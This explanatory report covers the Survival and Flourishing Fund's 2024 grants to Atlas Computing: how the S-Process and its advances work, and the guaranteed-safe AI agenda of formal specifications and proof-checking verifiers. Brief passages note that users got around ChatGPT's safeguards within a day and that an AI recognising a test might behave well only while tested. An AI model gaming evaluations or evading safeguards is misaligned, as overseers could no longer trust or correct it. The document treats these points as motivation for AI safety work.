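# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants to Atlas Computing for guaranteed-safe AI

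## Who are the fund and the grantee, and how does the fund decide?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant-recommending body whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It was the largest early backer of Atlas Computing, a small US nonprofit that builds tools for proving that an AI system's output meets stated requirements. SFF advanced Atlas $795,000 before comparing it with anyone else in the 2024 evaluation round. The round's recommendation was then $184,000, but Atlas kept the larger sum because of the fund's unusual rules.

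The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them and passes the results to donors, who make the gifts. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. That money had also come from Tallinn. Other donors have since joined some rounds, but Tallinn was the only one in the main 2024 round. He expected to give $19.86 million in connection with it, well above SFF's estimate of $5 million to $15 million.

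### Atlas Computing and its field

Evan Miyazono founded Atlas Computing in October 2023 after working at Protocol Labs, which develops software for decentralised data storage. When Atlas introduced itself on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, it had no office and two staff, Miyazono as chief executive and Daniel Windham as software lead. It described itself as a companion to Safeguarded AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple (known online as "davidad") was directing at ARIA, a British government research agency. Miyazono and Dalrymple had worked closely together at Protocol Labs, but Dalrymple was not on Atlas's staff and ARIA had given Atlas no money.

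Atlas relied on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project without charitable status. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* fundraising page lists Metagov (the Metagovernance Project) in that role. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 application rules, a nonprofit must be a charity or have one as its host before the fund can recommend a grant to it.

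In Atlas's field, a specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. A specification for a program that sorts lists might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, which shows one reason good specifications are hard to write.

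Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical proof to show that a program or design satisfies its specification. Unlike testing, which tries a program on only some inputs, a proof covers every input within the specification's scope. A proof does not protect against mistakes in the specification itself.

Guaranteed-safe AI applies this idea to AI systems. People accept a system's output only if it comes with checkable evidence that it meets a formal safety specification. The guarantee is relative to a model of the world, so a proof that a plan keeps a power grid stable strictly applies only to the modelled grid. Atlas wanted ordinary software, with no machine learning, to check the evidence.

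### From applications to dollar amounts

SFF calls its evaluation round the S-Process, where S stands for "simulation". Several evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate what each further dollar would be worth to each applicant, and software turns their estimates into recommended grants.

Applications for the 2024 round were due on 1 July. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), applicants also had to request a Speculation Grant, for the first time. This is a fast grant that the fund pays before a round and later deducts from the amount the round recommends. A volunteer called a Speculator, who has a budget for these grants, approves it. Speculators had until 17 July to pick applicants for the round, and an applicant whom no Speculator picked was not guaranteed a place.

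The announcement doesn't state how large the advance had to be. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender that year, puts the threshold at $10,000 in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). The grant table in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) is consistent with that figure, since 21 grantees had an advance of exactly $10,000 and none had a smaller one. Another nine had no advance, because Recommenders were free to take up applications that the Speculators had passed over.

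The round had twelve Recommenders and three tracks. The Main Track worked the same way as earlier rounds. The Freedom Track gave extra weight to issues such as free speech and the danger of AI concentrating authority. The Fairness Track did the same for issues such as monopoly, discrimination and access to AI in poorer countries. Every eligible application went to all three tracks.

| Source of recommendation | Recommenders | Planned budget | Amount recommended |
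|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $3–10 million | $11.78 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $1–3 million | $3.29 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1–3 million | $2.26 million |
| Synthetic mean Recommender | average of all 12 | none announced | $1.69 million |

Each Recommender gave every applicant a value function, a curve showing how much the next dollar is worth once the applicant has a given amount. In earlier rounds, Mowshowitz recalls, Recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money stopped having value, and how much the function curved. In 2024 they could build the curve from straight segments. This made it easy to treat an applicant's first $100,000 as a very high priority and anything beyond it as nearly worthless, which had been hard to express before.

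Tallinn filled in similar curves for the Recommenders, based on how much he wanted to defer to each, and these determined how much money each could direct. Mowshowitz estimates that about $1 million depended on one Recommender's decisions.

The software then cycled through the Recommenders. At each turn, it allocated one Recommender's next $1,000 to the applicant that person most valued funding, given what each applicant had already received. The cycle ran until no Recommender had money left. SFF also added a "synthetic mean Recommender", whose value functions were an equally weighted average of everyone else's. An applicant's total was the sum of its allocations from the three tracks and this synthetic Recommender. Tallinn could still make final adjustments, so a published figure may differ from the software's result.

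Turn-taking strongly affects who gets funded. Suppose there are six Recommenders and two applicants. One Recommender values the next dollar to applicant A at 10 and the other five value it at 0, while all six value the next dollar to applicant B at 3. A's average is below 2, so a committee that ranked applicants by average would fund B first and might never fund A. In the S-Process, the Recommender who favors A directs money to it from the first turn until their valuation of the next dollar to A falls below 3, and the other five cannot veto this.

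SFF intends its system to generally favour what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns against reading the results as the group's average opinion. In 2024, for example, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund received $530,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the other two tracks or the synthetic mean. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000, all from the Freedom Track, along with two public disendorsements from Recommenders. The synthetic mean favours applicants with broad support, but it directed only about 9% of the recommended money. A modest recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the group disliked an applicant, since it may only mean that nobody put the applicant near the top of the list.

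The Recommenders also didn't have time to look closely at most applicants. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge and three or four three-hour meetings to discuss them. He read most applications once and looked selectively at the linked documents. The best cases got a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes and seldom much more. He felt most confident when there was a hard-to-fake signal, such as a trusted person working on the project or vouching for it, and he concedes that this favours insiders.

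This is one participant's account, and SFF's list of 2024 grants includes a $200,000 unconditional gift from Tallinn to Mowshowitz, so it is not a detached one. Still, the admissions are easier to believe because they are unflattering to both Mowshowitz and the process. They describe the Freedom Track, whose three members worked apart from the rest, so the account is a poor guide to what the Main Track discussed.

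### Advances, deductions and the Speculators' budgets

The Speculators, by contrast, each decide alone. SFF started the scheme in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and $4 million between them. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* cautions that these grants reflect individual judgement and may not match the fund's long-term vision. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had roughly $20 million between them, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A typical budget was $400,000, so an advance the size of Atlas's probably drew on more than one Speculator's budget.

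Eighteen Speculators had agreed to let SFF publish their names. The list includes Mowshowitz and Dalrymple but does not link anyone to a particular grant.

The deduction works as follows. If Speculators have advanced an applicant Y dollars and the round recommends Z, the new payment is

max(0, Z − Y).

If an applicant has received a $100,000 advance and the round recommends $150,000, SFF recommends a further $50,000, for a total of $150,000. If the round recommends only $60,000, Z − Y is minus $40,000, so the new payment is zero and the applicant keeps the full $100,000. In effect, the applicant receives the larger of the two figures. SFF does not carry the unmatched $40,000 forward to later rounds as a debt.

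For seven grantees in the 2024 table, the advance was larger than the recommendation. The gap was widest for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which had an advance of $480,000 and a recommendation of $32,000.

An applicant thus loses nothing from an overlarge advance, except perhaps some reputation. The loss falls on the Speculator's budget, which SFF later raises or cuts according to how the round valued the grant. SFF calls the record entries behind these adjustments "impact futures." The Speculator receives no money personally.

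SFF's own example has a Speculator called Alice, who starts with a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the fictional Beta Institute. Her budget drops to $150,000. When the next round closes, SFF runs the software again in an evaluation mode to find out what that $50,000 was worth. The unit is the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gave in the round, which counts as exactly $1, so Beta's dollars can be worth at most that and will usually be worth less. If Alice is also a Recommender, SFF removes her own opinions from the calculation. (This is no remote possibility. Four of the six publicly named Recommenders of 2024 appear on the 2025 list of Speculators.)

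Say the answer is $33,000. Tallinn separately chooses a total sum for replenishing all the Speculators, and SFF shares it out in proportion to the value of their grants:

amount returned = value of the grant × (total replenishment ÷ total value of all the grants).

In the example, Tallinn sets the total at three times the value of all the grants. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which raises her budget from $150,000 to $249,000. She gains even though her grant was valued at only two-thirds of its face value. If Tallinn had set the multiple at one, she would have finished with $183,000. She breaks even on this grant at a multiple of about 1.5. A Speculator's budget therefore depends on the multiple Tallinn sets that year as well as on the quality of the Speculator's choices.

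The scheme rewards guessing what the next set of Recommenders will like, and it may also reward taking large risks. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter described a grant with a 10% chance of looking far better than all the others combined and a serious chance of doing great harm. If the value of a grant cannot fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget has reason to approve it, especially if other Speculators don't. The published formula sets a maximum value for a dollar but does not specify a minimum. But SFF lets Speculators spend their budgets on things the round is unlikely to value, so not all of them are necessarily trying to increase their budgets.

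SFF last updated its description of these rules on 28 February 2025, after it had paid Atlas, and it reserves the right to depart from them. A footnote to the 2024 results sets out the same deduction rule, so the later date hardly matters for the deduction. The budget formula is harder to date. The commenter on the Forum was already using its terms when the programme had about 20 Speculators and $10 million, so the mechanism is older than the 2025 page, but that page does not give the multiple that Tallinn chose for 2024.

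## How much did Atlas receive, and what did the 2024 round add?

Atlas received $795,000 in Speculation Grants, and the 2024 round added nothing to that. The most detailed record is an unofficial spreadsheet of the round's results. Its row for "Atlas Computing Institute" shows $167,000 from the Main Track, $17,000 from the synthetic mean Recommender and zero from the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The recommendation was therefore $184,000, for general support, with Metagov as the receiving charity. Under the deduction rule, the new payment was

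max(0, $184,000 − $795,000) = $0.

The advance exceeded the recommendation by $611,000.

### Where the figures come from

The spreadsheet's compiler is unknown. The topics column is labeled "Guessed", but most of the rest looks like a copy of an earlier version of SFF's own table. For instance, the Charter Cities Institute is followed by two asterisks, which SFF uses to mark public disendorsements, but the spreadsheet has no note explaining them.

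The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists no 2024 grant to Atlas on its own pages. Its results announcement had no entry for one in May 2025, and its running list of grants still had none on 21 November 2026. The running list also covers the Initiative Committee, a separate route for Tallinn's grants, so SFF did not just list the money under that committee instead.

Eleven rows account for the whole difference between the spreadsheet's totals and SFF's. The spreadsheet has ten rows that SFF's table lacks, including Atlas's, and SFF's table has one that the spreadsheet lacks, for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

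| Source of recommendation | Spreadsheet total | Less the ten rows | Plus Lightcone | Result | SFF's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11,779,000 | $440,000 | $439,000 | $11,778,000 | $11.78 million |
| Freedom Track | $3,368,000 | $110,000 | $28,000 | $3,286,000 | $3.29 million |
| Fairness Track | $2,499,000 | $244,000 | $0 | $2,255,000 | $2.26 million |
| Synthetic mean | $1,746,000 | $103,000 | $47,000 | $1,690,000 | $1.69 million |

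This can't confirm Atlas's own row, which cancels out of the sum. But it does suggest that the compiler copied the other recommendations accurately, and it means that SFF's totals exclude Atlas. The total for advances excludes Atlas too. SFF says it had advanced $0.85 million beyond the round's recommendations, and the seven excesses in its table add up to $847,256. Atlas's $611,000 would have raised that to about $1.46 million. The $19.86 million that Tallinn expected to give in connection with the round therefore doesn't include Atlas's money.

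The spreadsheet is less reliable for advances than for recommendations. It lists a $10,000 advance for the AI Futures Project, where SFF's table lists $190,000, and a $60,000 advance for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, where SFF's table lists $260,000. SFF may have corrected or added to these figures later. The two sources agree on most of the other large advances, but Atlas's $795,000 comes from the spreadsheet's advances column, so it needs confirmation from another source.

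SFF has not explained why Atlas is missing. Its announcement contains only "most" of the recommendations, with a warning that some grants might fall through and others might appear later. SFF could have dropped eight of the ten missing applicants because their advances were larger than their recommendations, leaving nothing to pay them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Australian National University (ANU) lab was in the same position and is still in the table, while the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford is missing although the spreadsheet shows $252,000 due to it.

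### The advance came months before the round

The best support for the $795,000 figure comes from Atlas's founder. Miyazono (2024) told supporters in *Atlas Computing updates* on 28 February 2024 that Atlas had "$800k in-flight in speculation grants from SFF". This matches the spreadsheet's figure after rounding, and Miyazono did not need the spreadsheet to know the amount. The plural "grants" is also consistent with more than one Speculator contributing.

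Atlas's accounts on Open Collective also support this. They show $805,000 from the "Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund", starting in April 2024. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts, and the recipient's accounts may show only the fund's name. The amount is within $10,000 of the advance, and the first payment arrived within about two months of Miyazono's message.

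We can only infer that this money came from SFF. SFF keeps its own donor-advised fund at a different institution, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, though it sometimes uses others. Atlas's accounts also list $360,000 from the community foundation, but the first gift came in March 2025, much too late to be money that was on its way a year earlier. The Silicon Valley Bank fund is the better match. The extra $10,000 could be a separate gift through the same fund.

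The Recommenders worked in the second half of 2024. Speculators had committed the money when Atlas was about four months old, at least four months before the 1 July application deadline. The preceding round had not counted the advance either, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) has no entry for Atlas among that round's results. In the 2024 round, a panel compared Atlas with other applicants for the first time.

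### How Atlas compares with other grantees

Atlas ranks fourth of the 89 applicants in the spreadsheet by total money distributed, but it ties for 34th with the AI Standards Lab by the amount recommended in the round. In the table below, Atlas's figures come from the spreadsheet, and the other figures match SFF's announcement.

| Grantee | Advance | Recommendation | New payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
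| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,120,000 | $1,621,000 | $501,000 | $1,621,000 |
| Atlas Computing | $795,000 | $184,000 | $0 | $795,000 |
| ANU lab | $480,000 | $32,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| Palisade Research | $230,000 | $586,000 | $356,000 | $586,000 |
| Topos Institute | $120,000 | $213,000 | $93,000 | $213,000 |

The ANU lab is the closest parallel to Atlas. The round recommended only 7% of what Speculators had advanced to the lab, compared with 23% for Atlas. In dollars, however, Atlas's advance exceeded its recommendation by more ($611,000, compared with $448,000 for the lab). Atlas's excess was the largest in the spreadsheet and made up more than a third of the total excess.

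The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, had a slightly larger recommendation than Atlas and a much smaller advance. All $213,000 came from the Freedom Track, the mirror image of Atlas's result, since nearly all of Atlas's came from the Main Track and none from Freedom. The year before, Topos had been in Atlas's position, with an advance of $70,000 and a recommendation of $4,000. A jump from $4,000 to $213,000 in a year, under a different panel, is a reason not to treat any one recommendation as a settled judgement of the applicant. (The two organisations also had financial ties. Topos Institute's *Supporters* page has both SFF and Atlas among its grantors.)

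### Why was the recommendation so much smaller than the advance?

The Recommenders may have valued Atlas less than the Speculators had, or they may have known that Atlas already had money and thought more would be less useful.

Suppose a Recommender thinks Atlas could make good use of $900,000 in all. If the Recommender ignores the advance and has enough money to direct, the round might recommend the full $900,000. The software would then subtract the $795,000 advance, and Atlas would get another $105,000. If the Recommender instead accounts for the advance and enters a curve that falls to zero after $105,000, the round would recommend at most $105,000. The software would still subtract $795,000, and Atlas would get nothing because the advance had been counted twice.

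Something like this is plausible, since SFF had adjusted for earlier funding in a previous round. In 2023 it took awards from another programme, Lightspeed Grants, into account to avoid giving applicants too much. Atlas also had other income by the time the Recommenders met. Protocol Labs first gave in May 2024 and a donor using Vanguard Charitable in July. This would make more funding less urgent even to someone who ignored SFF's advance.

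However, a large advance didn't rule out a large recommendation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the largest advance, and the Main Track alone recommended $1,508,000 for it. Nine applicants in the spreadsheet and SFF's table had advances of at least $200,000. The recommendations were larger than the advances for three of them (the Action Fund, Lightcone and Palisade) and smaller for the other six, including Atlas.

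Six out of nine would be likely even if no Recommender considered the advances. The applicants with the biggest advances will tend to be the ones that one or two Speculators were unusually enthusiastic about. When twelve other people look at the same applicants, many of the estimates will come down.

SFF also simulated how the Recommenders would have allocated a budget $5 million or $10 million larger. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists the applicants that would have gained at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what they had asked for. With the extra $10 million, the ANU lab would have gained $120,000 and Topos $70,000. Neither Atlas nor its fiscal sponsor is on the list. SFF may have left Atlas off for the same unknown reason that Atlas is missing from the main announcement, but the list does include Niagara University, another of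 the ten applicants missing from that announcement.

If the omission is meaningful, the Recommenders' interest in Atlas dropped quickly after the first $184,000, which would be expected under both readings. A lower valuation seems the more likely main cause, given how the Action Fund fared in the same track, but there is little evidence for this. The curves might settle the question, but SFF lets each Recommender decide whether to share them.

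### Atlas's other funders

In February 2024 Atlas depended almost entirely on SFF. Besides SFF's $800,000, Miyazono could name only $15,000 from Banyan Collective and $40,000 from ACX Grants, the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme. The $40,000 was for a workshop Miyazono co-organised and was meant to be regranted. Alexander was later one of the six Main Track Recommenders, but the published figures don't show which of them favoured Atlas.

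By the spring of 2026 Atlas had raised $2,070,077 through Open Collective. The largest sources were:

| Source | Amount | First gift |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund | $805,000 | April 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | March 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | February 2025 |
| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | May 2024 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | July 2024 |
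| Amazon | $75,000 | February 2026 |

If the first row is SFF's money, SFF supplied about 39% of the total and more than twice as much as any other source. Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable both manage money for many donors, so the original donors of that $530,000 are unknown.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000. According to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the money was for exploring topics in technical AI safety and developing proposals for future funding. Open Collective does not list Open Philanthropy as a donor. The grant may have come through one of the donor-advised funds, so adding it to the $2.07 million might count it twice.

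### SFF's later support

Atlas received nothing in SFF's 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list it, and neither does the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists applicants that the Recommenders would have funded with a larger budget. Atlas may not have applied, so its absence doesn't show that the panel turned it down.

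In 2026 SFF recommended $2,776,000 for Atlas, far more than before. Its running list shows $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Moskovitz. Only Lightcone and a company called Oath Technologies had more that year. The money was for general support, and the receiving charity was Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps start research organisations, instead of Metagov. By the spring Atlas had only $167,107 left in its Open Collective account, so it was close to needing a new source of funds.

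The 2026 recommendation shows that SFF's evaluators and donors still had confidence in Atlas. It isn't a verdict on the 2024 advance or on what Atlas did with the first $795,000, because Atlas was no longer proposing the same work. In November 2025, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) described a new strategy of helping specialists start organisations that would tackle neglected problems with powerful AI. By February 2026, Atlas was recruiting and raising money for it.

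### The separate recommendations for Earendil

SFF also ran a smaller round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. These are mechanisms built into AI chips that let others verify compliance with agreed rules. One of the applicants was Earendil, a company that grew out of Atlas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) has two recommendations for it:

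| Earendil project | Jaan Tallinn | Blake Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Layers | $682,000 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Standards Infrastructure | $547,000 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| Both | $1,229,000 | $113,000 | $1,342,000 |

Together they made up about a third of the round's $4.1 million, more than any other applicant received. The three funders were Borgeson, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Four Recommenders evaluated the applications, separately from the twelve in the main round.

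None of this was a grant to Atlas. Atlas's accounts show only $13,450 from Earendil, starting in February 2025. But Tallinn's share of the Earendil recommendations was considerably larger than the whole advance to Atlas. If both sets of grants went through in full, Tallinn put about $2 million into Atlas and its offshoots in 2024.

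## Why was Atlas funded, and how does its work fit guaranteed-safe AI?

Neither SFF nor the Speculators behind the advance seem to have explained publicly why they funded Atlas. The spreadsheet of 2024 results lists the purpose only as "general support". Atlas probably made its case to the Speculators in writing, since SFF requires a full application even for a fast grant, but there is no sign of a public copy.

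SFF's public list of Speculators includes Dalrymple and another prominent advocate of Atlas's approach, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The list is partial and dates from a year after the commitment, so it doesn't establish who approved the money.

Both men also helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which set out guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches. The paper appeared about three months after Miyazono reported the advance, so the Speculators were backing an idea that still went by other names, such as Dalrymple's "Open Agency Architecture". The closest thing to a rationale for the funding is the argument Atlas published that April.

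### Atlas's argument

Atlas Computing wanted to limit what AI systems can output, as a complement to training them to have good values. Users would write a specification that listed at least the basic safety requirements, and would examine it with software that uses no machine learning. An AI system would then propose solutions, each with evidence that it met the specification. Ordinary software would check the evidence and reject any proposal that failed.

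This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust or even understand the AI. Finding a solution and a proof may take a huge, opaque model, but a small program can check the result. Atlas contrasted this with Constitutional AI, in which a language model evaluates outputs against written principles. Those principles are too subtle for ordinary software to apply, so the method relies on a model, which might be wrong. Atlas proposed supplementing the principles with an objective minimum standard.

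Atlas also claimed that the work would be worthwhile even if the full system were never built. In *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, it argues that AI will probably become good at finding software flaws, and that the same model could then write both the patch and the attack. This favours attackers, who can strike at once, while defenders need time to install patches. Proving in advance that a program has no flaws of a certain kind leaves attackers none of that kind to exploit.

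There was some evidence that this could work. HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, produced verified software that kept an autonomous aircraft secure against a team of expert attackers with physical access to it. The obstacle was cost. Atlas cited one project in which verified code cost about twice as much as ordinary code, and it wanted AI tools to do four jobs:

- turn plain-language requirements into specifications
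- help people understand specifications, compare them and find their gaps
- write programs from specifications
- prove that the programs comply

The claim about defence is plausible, since a proof that a router cannot leak its keys is of little use to someone trying to steal them. But a tool that writes programs from specifications can also be used to write harmful ones, and attackers can still exploit weaknesses that a specification doesn't cover. The benefit also depends on the owners of power stations and hospitals replacing their old software, which they may be slow to do even if the proofs are free.

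The other half of Atlas's plan was much harder than the software work. It proposed a competition to forecast the toxicity of chemicals, modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures. Atlas hoped to show that a list of measurable biological effects could serve as a specification language for physical systems.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono describes Atlas as using the guaranteed-safe architecture to build narrow AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues divide that architecture into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and the verifier produces a guarantee that these effects meet the specification.

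They argue that this is worth the effort because testing can find failures but can't rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

The framework covers a wide range of rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

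| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
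| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

The lowest levels do not count as guaranteed-safe AI. Atlas's software tools would fit best around levels 3 and 5 for specifications, since people would either write the rules or audit rules that an AI had drafted. The tools could mostly do without a model of the outside world, because a requirement about a program's inputs and outputs doesn't depend on the weather or on human behaviour. The toxicity project did need such a model.

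Guarantees also vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that something never happens, such as two motors running at the same time. A weaker one is a proof that the probability of a failure is below, say, 1%. The weakest of the three is a proof that an estimate of the risk will approach a correct bound given enough computing time, which doesn't establish how wrong the estimate is now.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how errors in the world model weaken a proof. Suppose someone has proved that a system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system really stays safe is then at least

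(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this gives about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The true figure may be higher, but the proof can't show that. The proof also doesn't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

### What a proof establishes: sorting a list

Proofs have limits even for a sorting program, which involves no physics. Suppose someone tries to rule out a program that always returns an empty list by requiring that every item in the input appear in the output, and vice versa. A program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and comply, because both numbers appear in both lists. If the items were payments, one would be missing even though the proof contained no error.

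To close this gap, the specification must require each value to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Suppose a program starts with an empty list and inserts the input's items one at a time, each just before the first larger item. At the start, the list is in order and contains exactly the items inserted so far, which is none. Each insertion keeps both facts true, so when the input runs out, the list must be in order and contain exactly the input's items, whatever the input was. A machine can check each step of this argument.

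The proof still doesn't show that the program is fast enough to be useful, that the computer's memory works, or that the user wanted ascending order. Someone could add a time limit to the specification and a model of the memory chip to the assumptions, but they would have to think of these first.

### Safeguarded AI, then and now

In 2024, Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA was using physical systems such as the British electricity grid to study basic questions about models, specifications and proofs. Atlas meant to build tools that didn't depend on the answers, find users for them and learn what made them usable. Organisations that had already adopted Atlas's simpler tools might later take up ARIA's more readily.

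ARIA later cancelled its competition to fund a dedicated team to develop machine learning for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and that many of the necessary skills would probably "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its mathematical toolkit.

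It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. By then Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser.

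The programme has £59 million in total and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, on targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The earlier projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing until their planned end.

ARIA has moved much closer to where Atlas started, which supports Atlas's early judgement that software was the place to begin. But ARIA's reason for cancelling the machine-learning work also raises a doubt about Atlas's own work. If general models were going to learn to write proofs anyway, a small nonprofit could add little by helping them, and its money was better spent on the other parts of the problem.

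### Can proofs make the physical world safe?

The most detailed criticism of the agenda is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world isn't one. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

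Dickson thinks the threats people most fear from AI are far harder to model than a landing. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the body's 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell was near the limit of what scientists could do. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a living person in enough detail to set it up. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems before it becomes dangerous.

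Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that safety rarely requires precise prediction. For example, an engineer may need to know only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A model can leave the exact value open and still be sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could interact with proteins on the surface of a human cell to help the virus enter. If none could, the virus can't infect people, so there is no need to simulate a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

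This is a good answer to the demand for a perfect simulation. A commenter on Dickson's post likewise objected that the original proposals included much narrower checks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But whether a model is sound depends on facts about the world. Ammann's check would work only if surface proteins were the only route to harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

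Ammann's case is stronger where people can correct mistakes. In one design, an advanced controller runs a system while a simpler, more conservative one serves as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps. If it can't, the backup takes over. This design could suit a power grid but would help much less with a virus that has already escaped. Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, where safety is too hard to specify.

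Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* drew a distinction that matters more for Atlas, between proving that a program will behave as intended under attack, which is difficult but feasible, and proving that it will never harm anything else, which is much harder. The second proof would need a specification that describes every way every other system could fail, since a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone's database on the other side of the world.

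Most of Atlas's software plan falls on the feasible side of this line, so Dickson's objections do little to weaken it, though they apply fully to the toxicity project. A different objection to the software plan comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

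Secure infrastructure would make it harder for a hostile AI, or a person using one, to do damage, but it would not make the AI any less hostile. A funder could still reasonably pay for it, because Atlas's argument about defence doesn't depend on the full guaranteed-safe AI framework ever working.

### Has the bottleneck moved to specifications?

In 2024 Omohundro replied to Dickson that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Events have since supported that prediction. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) points out that finding a proof is a search problem, because a verifier only has to accept or reject each proposed proof. AI has often done well at search when given enough computing power.

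The change in cost is large. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) recalls that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. In a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote programs and proved them correct for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since then, so these rates probably understate what they can do now. (Amazon researchers have a toolkit for verified code called ATLAS, which has nothing to do with Atlas Computing.)

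Benchmark tasks are much smaller than real software, but AI has also been used on larger programs. In early 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops the Lean programming language, used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

This result is impressive, but its specification is unusually convenient because it fits in one sentence. The specification is also incomplete in the same way as the sorting example, since a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. No equivalent sentence exists for a web browser or a hospital's record system. Ammann, who is enthusiastic about the progress on proofs, says that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

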